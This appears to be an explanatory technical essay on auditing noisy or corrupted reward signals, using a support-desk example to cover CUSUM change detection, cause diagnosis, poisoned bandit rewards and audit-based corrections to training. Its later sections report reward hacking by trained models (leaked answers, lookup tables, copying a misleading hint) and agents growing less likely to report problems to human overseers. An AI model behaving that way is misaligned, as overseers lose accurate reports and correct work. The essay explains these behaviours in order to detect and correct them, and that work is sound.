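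The method also reduces the number of calls needed for the diagnosis. When the flag rate falls to 75%, the company only has to distinguish case A's average gap of +2 points from case B's of −3 points. It needs about 122 calls to show that the true rate has fallen, instead of about 445. Unchecked flags barely help the test of the disagreement rate, because they carry little information about whether they are wrong.

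The flags can also be useless or harmful. If the flag always read "resolved", the gap would vary exactly as much as the truth, and the combined estimate would be no better than the audits alone. If the flag were a coin toss, the gap would have a variance of 0.42, compared with 0.17 for the truth, and the company would need about two and a half times as many audited calls as it would without the flags.

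Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, addressed this by adding a weight λ:

estimated true rate = average r in the sample + λ × (average flag over the other tickets − average flag in the sample)

A λ of 1 gives the original method, and a λ of 0 ignores the flags. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased. When there are far more unaudited tickets than audited ones, the best λ is the covariance of r and r̂ divided by the variance of r̂. At baseline this λ is 0.975, so the company should give the flags almost full weight.

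Chen, Guo and Li (2026) turned this into a planning rule in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. With plenty of unaudited cases, using the best λ reduces the number of audits needed by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the reported and true values. At baseline ρ² is 0.89, so the company would need about a ninth as many audits to estimate the true rate equally well. If it had as many audited tickets as unaudited ones, the reduction would be half as large, about 44%. Chen and colleagues also point out that when both values are yes-or-no, no other unbiased method can do better in large samples.

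*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that intervals computed with λ are guaranteed to improve on those from audits alone only in large samples, although the paper that introduced λ says they "always improve". The company has to estimate λ from the same few audits, and the error in that estimate adds noise. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.2 with 27 audits and 0.1 with 102. If the flags were worthless, estimating λ on one half of the audits and applying it to the other would give 11% more variance than using the audits alone at n = 20.

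A second, less obvious problem arises if the company uses the same audits to choose λ and to calculate the interval. The usual formula then always gives a narrower interval than the audits alone would, even when the estimate is less accurate. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein structure predictions that had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth. With 20 labels, the intervals contained the right answer only 87% of the time. Using separate audits for the two steps avoids the problem but reduces precision when audits are few.

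The support desk's flags have a correlation of 0.94 with the truth at baseline, so neither warning would matter much to a company with 100 audits. But ρ² falls when the channel breaks, to 0.65 in case B and 0.68 in case C. The flags then reduce the number of audits needed by about two thirds instead of the planned nine tenths, so the company needs roughly three times as many audits as planned for the same precision. A company that sets its audit budget from a month when the log works will run short when the log fails, so it should plan with the correlation it expects from a broken channel.

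## Repeated audits over time

The counts so far are for one batch of calls. A company that audits 5% of its tickets all year gets new evidence every day, and a fault can start on any day. After every call, it needs to apply a rule that seldom raises a false alarm and detects a fault soon after it begins. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) traces it to quality control, from Shewhart's charts of 1931 to a rule that Page published in 1954.

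### The CUSUM rule

The mean time between false alarms is how long a rule runs, on average, before it raises an alarm on a working channel. The detection delay is how long it takes to raise an alarm once a fault has begun. A more sensitive rule shortens both. The usual approach is to set a minimum mean time between false alarms, say 10,000 audits, and look for the rule that meets it with the shortest delay.

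Page's rule is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Suppose that the flag is normally wrong on 2% of tickets and that a fault would raise this to 7%. The company keeps a running score, which starts at zero. After each audit it adds the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of that result under the fault divided by its probability on a working channel:

- flag wrong: ln(0.07 / 0.02) = +1.253
- flag right: ln(0.93 / 0.98) = −0.052

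If the score drops below zero, the company puts it back to zero. If the score reaches a threshold b, the company raises the alarm. In symbols, with Z for the number added after audit n,

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ)

One wrong flag raises the score by as much as 24 right flags lower it. A working channel produces a wrong flag about every 50 audits, so the score usually returns to zero before the next wrong flag. In a faulty channel, wrong flags come about every 14 audits and the score climbs. Because the score stops at zero, a long healthy record doesn't count as evidence against a new fault. The company also never has to guess when the fault began, because the score always equals the evidence for a fault that began at the most likely moment.

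How fast the score climbs depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount that one observation adds when the fault is real:

I = 0.07 × ln(0.07 / 0.02) + 0.93 × ln(0.93 / 0.98) = 0.0877 − 0.0487 = 0.039

The divergence is zero if the fault leaves the error rate unchanged, and it grows as the two rates move apart. If γ is the required mean time between false alarms, a threshold of ln γ is high enough, and the delay is then roughly

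delay ≈ ln γ / I

For γ = 10,000, this is 9.21 / 0.039, or about 236 audits. At an audit rate of 5%, that takes about 4,700 tickets. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 59 audits, because the number of audits grows with the logarithm of γ.

Lorden proved in 1971 that no rule can do better than this formula when false alarms are very rare. He measured the worst-case delay over every possible starting time of the fault and every possible record before it. In 1986 Moustakides showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure for any γ, provided the threshold makes the mean time between false alarms exactly γ.

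At the support desk, a threshold of 9.21 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 audits between false alarms, but a closer calculation for these two error rates puts the average at roughly half a million. Lowering the threshold to about 5.2 brings the average near 10,000 and shortens the delay in detecting a fault to about 120 audits. Repeating the 95-call single-batch test would take about 118 audits to detect a fault that began with a new batch, but it would raise a false alarm about every 2,300 audits. The rest of this section uses the simple formula that gave the 9.21 threshold, because it is easier to follow and underestimates the time between false alarms.

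A CUSUM also has to be designed for a fault of a particular size. If the fault raises the error rate only to 4%, a CUSUM built for 7% has an average step of almost exactly zero and may take a very long time to reach its threshold. One built for 4% would take about 1,160 audits. The statistician Tze Leung Lai, whose work Tartakovsky and colleagues review, dealt with unknown sizes in 1998 by averaging the evidence over a range of possible faults, within a window of recent observations. He showed that, as false alarms become rare, the detection delay is the same to first order as if the fault's size were known.

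### Naming the cause

An alarm on the disagreement rate points to the channel, but a company deciding between retraining and repair must distinguish between several causes. This requires sequential change diagnosis, in which a rule determines both when to raise an alarm and which cause to select from a list drawn up in advance. According to Tartakovsky and colleagues, in 1995 Nikiforov published the first theory of this problem that assumes the worst-case change time, and Lai extended it to dependent data in 2000.

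Warner and Fellouris (2022), in *Sequential Change Diagnosis Revisited and the Adaptive Matrix CuSum*, put a limit on misattribution. If the true cause is i and the change comes after observation ν, they require

P(named cause ≠ i | no alarm before the change) ≤ β

for every cause on the list and for as many values of ν as possible. Nikiforov's original limit applied when the change was there from the start. That is the worst case for delay, but it can be the easiest case for naming the cause.

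At the support desk, the company can keep one CUSUM score per cause. Each audited ticket gives a flag and a true outcome. The last column of the table covers cases A and C occurring together, with 68% of tickets solved, 7% wrongly accepted and 25% correctly recorded as unsolved.

| Audited ticket | Share at baseline | Added to score for A | Added to score for C | Added to score for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
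| Solved, flag 1 | 78% | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| Unsolved, flag 1 | 2% | 0 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Unsolved, flag 0 | 20% | +0.22 | 0 | +0.22 |

Case B needs no score, because one confirmed wrong rejection gives the fault away, after 20 audits on average.

The simplest method is to stop when any score reaches the threshold and name its cause. Whether this is safe depends on how the scores for the wrong causes behave after the change. In case C, the score for A falls by 0.004 per audit on average, and in case A the score for C falls by 0.023, so both tend to stay near zero. *Worst-Case Misidentification Control in Sequential Change Diagnosis using the min-CuSum* (Warner and Fellouris, 2023) proves that, for independent data streams of which only one can change, the probability of misattribution falls exponentially as the threshold rises, whenever the change comes. In the paper's example with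 three streams, the main term of the bound is 6 × b × e^(−b), where b is the threshold, or about 0.6% at a threshold of 9.2. A threshold high enough to prevent false alarms would then largely prevent misattribution as well.

This breaks down if causes can occur together. When tickets get harder and accepted errors rise in the same month, the score for "both" gains 0.050 per audit, but the score for C alone gains 0.043. With three scores running, the threshold must rise by ln 3 to 10.3, and the score for "both" reaches it after about 205 audits on average. By then the score for C alone is about 8.8, so the evidence favours "both" over C by only about 5 to 1, and in an unlucky sample C reaches the threshold first. The company would then repair the flag and leave an agent that can't handle the new tickets. In Warner and Fellouris's simulations where two of three streams changed at once, the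 most common wrong answer they plotted was that only one of the two had changed.

A more careful rule names a cause only when two conditions hold. The evidence for that cause over "nothing has changed" must reach b, and the evidence for it over every other cause on the list must reach a separate threshold h. For a family of such rules, Warner and Fellouris bound the delay by roughly

max( b / I , h / I* )

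where I is the divergence of the true cause from normal operation and I* is its divergence from the most similar rival. Naming the cause takes longer than noticing the change when two causes resemble each other more than either resembles normal operation. For "both" against C alone, I* is only 0.0075. If the company wants evidence of 100 to 1, h is 4.6, and it needs about 610 audits to name the cause of a change it could notice in 205. It need not wait in silence, of course. It can pause training at 205 and go on calling.

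The same expression covers the proof that flags alone cannot distinguish case A from case B. The divergence between the two cases on the flags is zero, so dividing h by it gives an infinite delay, whatever rule is used.

### How the healthy months mislead

An older method, the Matrix CuSum, compares every pair of causes directly and keeps a running score for each pair. Warner and Fellouris show that it can be badly wrong about the cause when the change comes late, because the scores include observations from before the change, which may happen to look more like one cause than another.

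In the support desk example, C alone describes a normal ticket slightly better than "both" does, by 0.011 on average, because it is closer to normal conditions. After 1,000 healthy audits, C leads by about 11 points, though neither C nor "both" has happened. If both problems then begin, the lead shrinks by only 0.0075 per audit and takes about 1,400 audits to disappear. Long before that, the score for C passes its threshold and the company names the wrong cause, a mistake that becomes more likely the longer the healthy period lasts.

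Lai's remedy was to use only a window of recent data. The window must be long enough to detect the change and short enough to exclude most of the data from before it, and it isn't clear how to choose its length. Warner and Fellouris instead restart a cause's comparisons each time that cause's CUSUM score returns to zero, which happens often while nothing is wrong. The last time the score was zero is also an estimate of when the change began.

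They tested the methods on two streams of normally distributed numbers whose mean could rise from 0 to 1. When both streams could change together, the Matrix CuSum's worst-case probability of misattribution was close to 1, even with a generous allowance for delay. The probability was not much above 0.2 for their method and for the simple rule that names the first score to cross its threshold. When only one stream could change, the differences between the methods vanished as the allowance grew. They prove that misattribution is controlled for a certain set of starting times, but only conjecture that this holds for all starting times.

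All these methods assume that the true cause is on the list. If the callers become careless and the company has not listed that possibility, the rule will eventually select the listed cause that best fits their records.

### Changes that should not raise an alarm

An engineer who looks after the log doesn't need to know that tickets have become harder, only that the alarm will not go off because of it. Lau and Tay (2019), in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change*, studied this version of the problem. Their example is a motor bearing with a vibration sensor. The readings change when the bearing fails, which is the critical change, and also when the motor goes from idle to active, which is a nuisance change. A failed bearing also vibrates differently at each speed, so there are four distributions to keep apart:

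| | No fault | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before the nuisance change | f | g |
| After the nuisance change | fₙ | gₙ |

Lau and Tay's statistic directly compares two kinds of explanation for the data. In the first, there has been a fault over some recent stretch, under either the old or the new conditions. In the second, there has been no fault, but the nuisance change can occur at whatever moment fits the data best. The alarm goes off only when the first explains the data much better than the best version of the second. A more obvious method is to watch for any change, decide which kind it was, and start again from the new normal if it was a nuisance, but Lau and Tay point out that a mistake at the first stage carries over into the next.

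With a threshold b, the rule's mean time between false alarms is provably at least e^b / 2, no matter when the nuisance change occurs. The worst-case delay is at most about b / I, where I is now the smallest of the four divergences of g and gₙ from each of f and fₙ. In simulations on 4,096 signals, where the fault shifted the mean and the nuisance raised the variance, the rule detected the fault faster than the two-stage method when false alarms had to be rare.

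In the support desk example, case A is the nuisance and the rise in accepted errors in case C is the fault. The smallest of the four divergences is 0.039, the same as without any nuisance. Ignoring harder tickets lengthens the delay only slightly, from about 235 audits to 252, because harder tickets don't change the share of wrong flags.

The outcome is very different if the nuisance produces wrong flags. In the earlier product-launch example, the flag wrongly accepted 1% of easy tickets and 11% of hard ones, and the share of hard tickets rose from 10% to 60%. That raises wrong flags from 2% to 7% without any fault. A fault that adds 5 points in each group also raises them to 7%. A monitor that records only whether each flag was wrong cannot distinguish the two, so the smallest divergence is zero and the bound on the delay is infinite. If callers also record whether each ticket was easy or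 hard, the smallest divergence is 0.030 and the bound is about 326 audits. Lau and Tay's proof that their rule is optimal likewise requires that the fault not look too much like the nuisance.

A manager deciding whether to retrain would instead treat harder tickets as the critical change and extra wrong flags as the nuisance. She would need about 1,330 audits, because a fall in the true rate from 78% to 73% is much harder to detect than a rise in wrong flags from 2% to 7%.

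### When to spend the audits

All these delays are in audits. To turn them into tickets, the company divides by the audit rate, so a higher rate finds faults sooner and costs more. Suppose that a call costs $4, that an undetected fault does $1 of harm per ticket, and that a fault begins about once every 100,000 tickets. If a is the audit rate and each fault takes 236 audits to find, the cost per ticket is

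4a + (236 / a) / 100,000

The two terms are equal at the cheapest rate, which is √(236 / 400,000), or 2.4%. The cost is then about 19 cents per ticket, compared with 25 cents at a rate of 5%. Because of the square root, a company whose faults are four times as frequent should audit only twice as often. A company probably won't know the frequency or the harm very well, but a wrong guess that leads it to audit at twice the cheapest rate adds only 25% to the cost.

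The company can detect faults much sooner by varying its audit rate with the CUSUM score. Another audit is worth more when the score is positive, because a score of zero gives no sign of trouble. On a working channel, about half of all audits take place at a score of zero. The company could therefore audit 2.9% of tickets at zero and 20% above it, and still average 5% over the healthy months. With a threshold of 9.2, the average delay in detecting a fault drops from about 4,400 tickets to about 1,700. The rate of false alarms per audit stays the same because audited tickets are still chosen at random.

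This works only if results come back quickly. If callers have to wait four weeks to see whether a repair lasts, the score is always four weeks old, and so is the decision to audit more. (An agent that could tell when the rate was low would be another problem.)

### A cheap alarm that triggers the audits

Every ticket already comes with a free flag, so one option is to monitor the flags and call customers only when the flags look wrong. Tests for deteriorating rewards, such as those in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, could serve as the trigger, and so could a CUSUM on the flags. After a fall from 80% to 75%, each flag adds 0.0074 to the CUSUM on average. With a threshold that gives one false alarm per 200,000 tickets, the CUSUM detects the fall after about 1,650 tickets. The auditor can then call a batch of 95 customers to check for a fault in the channel.

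With this method, the company makes about 95 calls over 200,000 healthy tickets, compared with 10,000 if it audited 5% of tickets all the time. The method is also faster in case A, but it is slower in case B, because constant audits would find a wrong rejection after about 400 tickets on average.

In case C it fails, because the flag stays at 80% after the decline and the trigger goes off only by chance. On average, the company waits 200,000 tickets or more for a false alarm that leads to useful calls. Over that many tickets, the decline leaves 10,000 extra customers without help, compared with about 240 if the company audits 5% of tickets throughout.

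Training on a flawed verifier will often raise the reported reward, so a trigger should respond to an unexplained rise as well as a fall. When the flag rate stays level, as in case C, the company needs audits that don't depend on the flags. Auditing 1% of tickets in the background would find the fault after about 23,600 tickets. This is slow, but it requires 2,000 calls per 200,000 tickets instead of 10,000, and the trigger still responds to visible drops.

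### Contaminated audit records

Repeating an audit does not help if something corrupts its results. Suppose that a share ε of the audit records are false and that what they say has nothing to do with the tickets. Perhaps a contractor invents some of his calls. If the false records all say "flag wrong" before the fault and "flag right" after it, the company sees these rates of wrong flags:

- before: 0.02 × (1 − ε) + ε
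- after: 0.07 × (1 − ε)

The two are equal when ε is 4.8%. At or above that level, false records can hide the change completely, however many calls the company makes. Below it, they slow detection. At 2% contamination, the company would see a rise from about 4.0% to 6.9%, and even a CUSUM built for those rates would need about 1,000 audits instead of 236. A smaller change takes fewer false records to hide.

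That is the worst case, with contamination present from the beginning. A clean baseline of 2% makes it harder to hide a fault from the company. Someone replacing records at random would have to replace 71% of them to bring the visible rate from 7% back to 2%, but only 5.1% to fake a fault on a working channel, because wrong flags are rare and a few invented ones stand out. Someone who can choose which records to alter needs only about 5% for either purpose. The company should therefore have someone else repeat the calls that raised an alarm before it stops training.

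### Audits of training runs in 2026

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run with far more verifiers than the support desk has. The company General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to work as a small organisation, in which a "CEO" agent can hire up to eight specialists. The agents share one reward, and their tasks come from 147 environments. The paper lists reward hacks, including leaked reference answers, solutions that agents could recover from the environment, lookup tables, and scores that a constant answer could reach. It treats network access and behaviour outside the environment's rules separately from these hacks.

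Such hacks belong to case C, because the reported reward holds up or rises while the work gets worse. They can also be specific to one environment. Suppose audits are spread evenly across 147 environments and the verifier's error rate in one of them rises from 2% to 7%. The pooled error rate rises by only 0.03 percentage points, and a CUSUM on it would need about 3 million audits to detect the change. With a separate score for each environment, detection takes 236 audits in the affected environment, or about 35,000 in total. The threshold can stay the same, since each audit moves only one score. Li's monitor had the same advantage because it tested each topic separately.

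Zarov and colleagues also repeated a set of safety evaluations at checkpoints during training. The agents almost always refused harmful actions. For example, at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report at every checkpoint. But in two of three scenarios, the agents became persistently less likely to report problems to their human overseers. In the third, reporting dipped in mid-training and later recovered, so a single evaluation at the end would have missed the dip. Zarov and colleagues suggest that training never rewarded such reporting, but note that their experiments do not isolate this cause.

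*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) opens with a table of symptoms and the first check to make for each. When the reported reward rises while scores on a separate evaluation fall, the first check is to look at the components of the reward and run a behavioural audit, which examines what the model does as well as whether its answers are right. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

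This is a triggered audit with a better trigger than the flags alone. It runs when the reward and an outside measurement differ, so it can catch case C if the evaluation doesn't share the verifier's fault. The evaluation has to be large enough, though. Verma reports that the ranking in one comparison changed when he extended it from 36 samples to 500. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 8 points with 36 samples and about 2 with 500, so a small evaluation will often fall by several points by chance. When an evaluation result changes and can't be reproduced, the first step in Verma's table is to check the measurement, including the sample size, the decoding settings and the code that extracts the answers.

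## What verified rewards buy a system that is still learning

So far, audit results have gone to people who decide whether to repair the log or retrain the agent. The company can also feed the results into training, so that the agent can learn which replies solve problems even while nobody knows what is wrong with the flags. The number of calls the company needs for this depends on how much better the best reply is than the others, whereas the number needed for a diagnosis depends on the size of the fault.

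### How a few altered flags ruin a learner

The simplest model is the bandit problem. Suppose the support agent chooses one of K standard replies for each of T tickets. Its regret is

T × (true success rate of the best reply) − expected number of tickets solved

With accurate rewards, a good algorithm's regret grows only in proportion to log T, because it makes most of its mistakes early.

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, add an attacker who intercepts each reward and can change it to any value between 0 and 1. A strong attacker first sees which action the learner chose and what it truly earned. A weak attacker has to fix the alterations before the learner chooses. The learner, for its part, can pay to see the true reward of the action it has just taken, which is an audit in the sense used here. The main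 results differ in what each side can do:

| Result | Attacker | Verified rewards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1 | Strong, alters order log T rewards | None | Order T |
| Theorems 2 and 3 | Strong, no limit | Order log T, necessary and sufficient | Order log T |
| Theorem 4 | No limit | At most N | At least order T√(K/N) |
| Theorem 5 | Weak, alterations total at most C | At most B | Roughly the smaller of C and T/√B |

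In the attack in Proposition 1, the attacker picks a bad action and changes the reward to 0 whenever the learner does anything else. This makes the bad action look best, so the learner soon stops trying the others and the attacker has almost no rewards left to change.

Suppose an agent uses the standard UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm to choose between two replies that solve 80% and 70% of tickets. UCB adds a bonus of √(8 ln t / n) to each reply's observed success rate, where t is the number of tickets so far and n is the number of times that reply has been used, and picks the reply with the higher total. If an attacker makes the better reply always appear to fail, the agent uses it only about 220 times in a million tickets. The attacker has to change about 175 flags that should have read "resolved", and the agent solves about 100,000 fewer tickets than it could have.

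An ordinary bug could do the same. If the software loses every closing click that follows one kind of reply, the agent stops giving that kind of reply, and fewer than 0.02% of all flags are ever wrong.

Rangi and colleagues also show that an attacker needs at least order log T alterations. UCB eventually tries every action at least log(t/2) times, whatever rewards it receives, so fewer alterations would have too little effect among the accurate rewards. A weak attacker needs far more because it must alter rewards before it can see whether doing so is necessary. It needs a total of order T to make BARBAR, the algorithm from *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, fail.

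### Full recovery without a diagnosis

Rangi and colleagues' simplest defence, Secure-ETC (for "explore, then commit"), has three steps:

1. Try the different replies and call the customer every time, ignoring the flags.
2. Stop when the chance that the apparent best reply is not the best has fallen to 1/T.
3. Use that reply for all remaining tickets, with no more calls, and go on ignoring the flags.

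The attacker can alter any number of flags without affecting the agent, which never uses them. The 1/T in the second step keeps the expected regret from a wrong choice negligible. Committing to the 70% reply would waste up to 100,000 tickets in a million, but the probability of this is one in a million, so it adds at most a tenth of a ticket to the expected regret.

If the company knew that the gap between the two replies was 10 points, about 840 calls for each reply would reduce the chance of choosing the wrong one to one in a million, by the normal approximation. Using the worse reply 840 times loses 84 solved tickets, compared with the 100,000 lost to the attack. Detecting a rise in wrong flags from 2% to 7% takes only 95 calls, but those calls don't show which reply is better. However, a company that finds and repairs the fault gets a million usable flags back, which Secure-ETC never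 does.

The company doesn't know the gap, so it can't fix the number of calls in advance. If the replies solved 80% and 79% of tickets, a company that made 840 calls for each would pick the wrong one about 31% of the time, and a wrong pick would leave some 10,000 more tickets unsolved. The second step therefore continues until it reaches a set level of confidence. The expected number of calls grows in proportion to log T over the gap squared, so a gap of 1 point takes about a hundred times as many calls as a gap of 10 points.

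Theorem 2 shows that no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer than order log T verified rewards. In the proof, the attacker reports 0 on every ticket, so only the verified rewards carry information. After N of them, the chance of choosing a wrong action is still at least about e^(−N × KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actions' reward distributions. For replies that work 80% and 70% of the time, the divergence is about 0.026, so reducing that chance to one in a million takes more than 500 verified rewards.

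Secure-ETC has a small probability of exploring until the last ticket. For users who want to avoid this risk, Rangi and colleagues offer Secure-UCB, which mixes verified exploration with ordinary use of the best reply. Its expected regret and expected number of verifications both grow like log T, whatever the attacker does (Theorem 3).

### A fixed budget of calls

A company with a fixed budget can't wait for confidence. Suppose it can verify at most N tickets and the attacker has no limit. Theorem 4 then puts the regret of any algorithm, in the worst case, at no less than

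c × T × √(K / N)

where c is a constant. For T = 1,000,000, K = 10 and N = 10,000, the expression without c is about 31,600. Rangi and colleagues don't state c, but the steps of their proof give about 0.19 for ten actions, so the agent loses at least 6,000 tickets or so. Halving that takes four times as many calls.

The proof uses a case in which one reply is slightly better than the other nine and every unverified reward is a coin toss. The worst gap for 10,000 calls is about 1.3 points, which is too small to find reliably but large enough to matter over a million tickets. This is consistent with the log T result, because that result holds the gap fixed as T grows, while Theorem 4 lets it depend on the number of calls. If a call counts as much as an unsolved ticket, the total of calls and lost tickets grows at least like T^(2/3) in the worst case.

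Because real faults are limited, an algorithm can get some use out of the unverified flags too. Secure-BARBAR, which works against a weak attacker, verifies each reply's first B/K uses. Later it also uses the flags to estimate success rates, but keeps each estimate within a set distance of the verified average. With 1,000 verified uses per reply and a 5% allowance for error, that distance is about 4.3 percentage points plus a small margin. This limits the damage from badly corrupted flags while still letting the agent benefit from the number of flags when they are only slightly corrupted.

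By Theorem 5, regret is roughly the smaller of C and T/√B, plus the usual logarithmic term. With B = 10,000 and T = 1,000,000, T/√B is 10,000. In case B, the lost clicks bring C to 50,000, so T/√B is the smaller value. Without verification, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than C, so the verification calls seem to help a great deal.

The full bound is much larger than T/√B, however, because it multiplies that term by powers of K and by two logarithms. With ten replies and 5% error allowances, the bound exceeds a million even if the unstated constant is 1. In a run of this length, the calls therefore don't lower the guaranteed regret. The theorem describes how regret grows in very long runs, and Secure-BARBAR may well do better in practice, but Rangi and colleagues report no experiments with it. They also sketch a similar result against a strong attacker, but it requires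 knowing C in advance, and they leave the case of unknown C open.

### Verified answers expire

All these theorems assume that each action's true rewards come from a fixed distribution, though the corruption can change from ticket to ticket.

Secure-ETC shows what happens otherwise, because it makes its final choice early. Suppose that at ticket 500,000 a product update lowers the better reply's success rate from 80% to 60%. The agent keeps using that reply, and it solves 50,000 fewer of the remaining tickets than it would with the 70% reply. Its verified answers were correct when the company collected them, but the update has made them outdated.

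Further calls don't solve the problem if the old answers stay in the average. An agent with 10,000 verified answers averaging 80% needs another 10,000 averaging 60% before the overall average drops to 70%. The more answers the company has already paid to verify, the longer the agent takes to adjust its estimate.

Research on changing bandits deals with this by discarding old data. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines an ordinary bandit algorithm with a change detector and scheduled forced exploration. When the detector raises an alarm, the method clears all its records and restarts the bandit algorithm. Forced exploration is necessary because a good learner rarely uses inferior actions. If the 70% reply improved to 90%, an agent that had stopped using it would never detect the change.

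They measure regret against the best action at each moment. If the underlying algorithm has regret of order √T in a fixed world, theirs has regret of order √((m + 1) × T) after m abrupt changes, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a run with three changes has about twice the regret of a run with none. The theorem requires enough time between changes to collect samples before and after each one. With two replies and a million tickets, the prescribed schedule forces the agent to try both replies only about once every 540,000 tickets, so a million-ticket run can't meet this requirement if anything changes.

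The experiments use a more practical version in which the detector also monitors the learner's ordinary choices. Over 50,000 rounds, with no minimum time between changes, this version had lower regret than the competing methods, although its advantage shrank when changes were frequent. In a separate test with continuous drift, it did best when the drift was slow. When the drift was fast, a method that gradually discounts old data outperformed it in two of the three reward models, but that method was given the true amount of drift in advance.

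This model includes noise but no corruption. If the detector monitored the support desk's flags, it would restart the agent in case B as well as in case A. No published theorem seems to cover corrupted rewards, paid verification and a changing environment together.

One obvious combination is to run the change detector on the phone calls alone. The flags then can't distort the detector's results, and the agent faces an ordinary changing bandit with fewer observations. But the calls have to continue for as long as the world can change. By the simple formula for detection delay, detecting a fall from 80% to 60% takes about 90 calls. If the company spreads 3,000 calls evenly over a million tickets, about 30,000 tickets pass before the alarm, and the agent loses 3,000 of them by using the wrong reply. With 50,000 calls, it loses about 180. With only 100 calls, the alarm would usually come too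 late to be useful.

This calculation applies only to the reply the agent currently uses. To notice that another reply has improved, the agent has to try it occasionally and verify the result. If nothing has changed, each trial earns less reward than the current reply would have.

### How accepted errors grow

A language model chooses among an enormous number of possible responses, not a short list, and an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probability of many others. Moya and colleagues analyse this case for a fixed verifier that passes every correct response and some wrong ones. They treat training as continuous gradient ascent on the reward, with exact gradients.

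Let p be the share of responses that the verifier passes and q the share of those that are wrong. The correct share is then p × (1 − q), and for small changes

change in correct share = (1 − q) × change in p − p × change in q

Training raises p. If q also rises fast enough, the second term outweighs the first, and the true reward falls while the reported reward rises. At the support desk, q is 2 in 80 (2.5%) at baseline and 7 in 80 (8.75%) in case C. With p still at 80%, the true rate falls by 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 points.

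Whether q rises depends on two forces. The first, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, arises because accepted errors earn rewards. These rewards push each update towards producing more such errors, and the push grows with the errors' share. The second force, leakage, can raise or lower q. Suppose the support agent's good replies sound more confident than its rejected ones, and its misleading replies sound more confident still. An update that teaches the agent to sound confident will then favour the misleading replies most. If misleading replies sounded less confident than good ones, the same update would hold them back.

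In Moya and colleagues' simulated bandit, hack bias starts at 4q and leakage at −1, so q should rise at the start only if it exceeds 25%. The results fit this prediction. Correctness fell throughout when half of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, improved and then declined when 30% were wrong, and kept improving when 10% were. The researchers could also change the leakage to +1 by altering only the rejected responses, and the formula then predicts that q will grow from any starting share. A low error rate at the start of training is therefore reassuring only if the leakage is not positive, and the reported record doesn't show whether the leakage is positive.

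### Correcting the update with audits

No correction based on the training record alone is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct responses, so Moya and colleagues add audits of accepted responses. Their basic idea is to subtract from each training update the direction that would make the audited errors more likely. But a correct response may share features with a wrong one, and subtracting that direction can then make both rarer.

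Their remedy is a projection. Write g for the direction that raises acceptance fastest and h for the direction that does the same for accepted errors. The method removes from h the part that lies along g:

h⊥ = h − (g·h / g·g) × g

It then subtracts a multiple λ of h⊥ from the update. To first order, moving along h⊥ leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. Accepted responses are either correct or wrong, so when the correction lowers the rate of accepted wrong responses, it raises the rate of accepted correct ones by the same amount.

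Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, with g = (2, 0) and h = (1, 1). The direction that raises correct responses is g − h = (1, −1). Subtracting h lowers accepted errors at a rate of 2 and doesn't change correct responses. The projected direction h⊥ is (0, 1), and subtracting it lowers accepted errors and raises correct responses, each at a rate of 1.

Theorem 5.1 gives the conditions under which this works. If λ is large enough for the correction to outweigh the verifier's push towards errors, accepted errors become rarer and correct responses more common. The second part of the theorem limits the share of errors over time:

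q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) × q(0) + (D / 4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

D is an upper limit on the verifier's push towards errors, and κ is a lower limit on how effectively the correction can act. The initial share of errors fades away, but a constant push leaves some errors, and doubling λ halves the upper limit on their share.

The theorem also assumes full coverage, meaning the audits include every accepted error that the model has any chance of producing during the run. Nobody could audit a support agent that thoroughly. Moya and colleagues point out that partial coverage is enough if the audited errors resemble the others, so that an update against some of them also works against the rest. Random sampling also helps. If the company audits a random quarter of accepted responses and counts each error it finds four times, its estimate of h is right on average. At low audit rates, however, the large weights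 make the estimate noisy, so a single update may go the wrong way.

The guarantee doesn't cover a fault like case B, because the method audits only accepted responses, so it would never check a lost click. The theorem also assumes that the mix of prompts and the standard of correctness stay fixed, so, like those of Rangi and colleagues, it doesn't cover a changed environment.

### A test on a small language model

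Moya and colleagues tested the correction with real training updates on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. Each prompt gives six digits and a rule that replaces each digit with a pair of digits, so the correct answer has twelve digits. The verifier checks only the last two. The prompt also contains a hint that ends with the correct pair but is wrong before that, so a model can earn the reward by copying the hint.

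The researchers first taught the model both to solve the task and to copy the hint. They then trained it on the verifier's rewards for 20 rounds, or 320 responses, and repeated this with five random seeds. The averages on new prompts were:

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Correct without the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | – |
| No audits | 99.4% | 2.2% | – |
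| Audits of all accepted responses | 98.9% | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| Audits of half | 99.1% | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| Audits of a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% | 96.1% |

Without audits, the model passed the verifier almost every time but almost never solved the task. Audits reversed this. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses worked nearly as well as auditing all of them, and took about 72 audits per run instead of 293.

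The projection helped less than the theory might suggest. At every audit rate, the simpler correction without the projection ended slightly higher, though the differences are small for five runs. The projection did speed up learning. With full auditing, the model was right 85% of the time after five rounds, compared with 66% without the projection, although the two versions used different numbers of audits.

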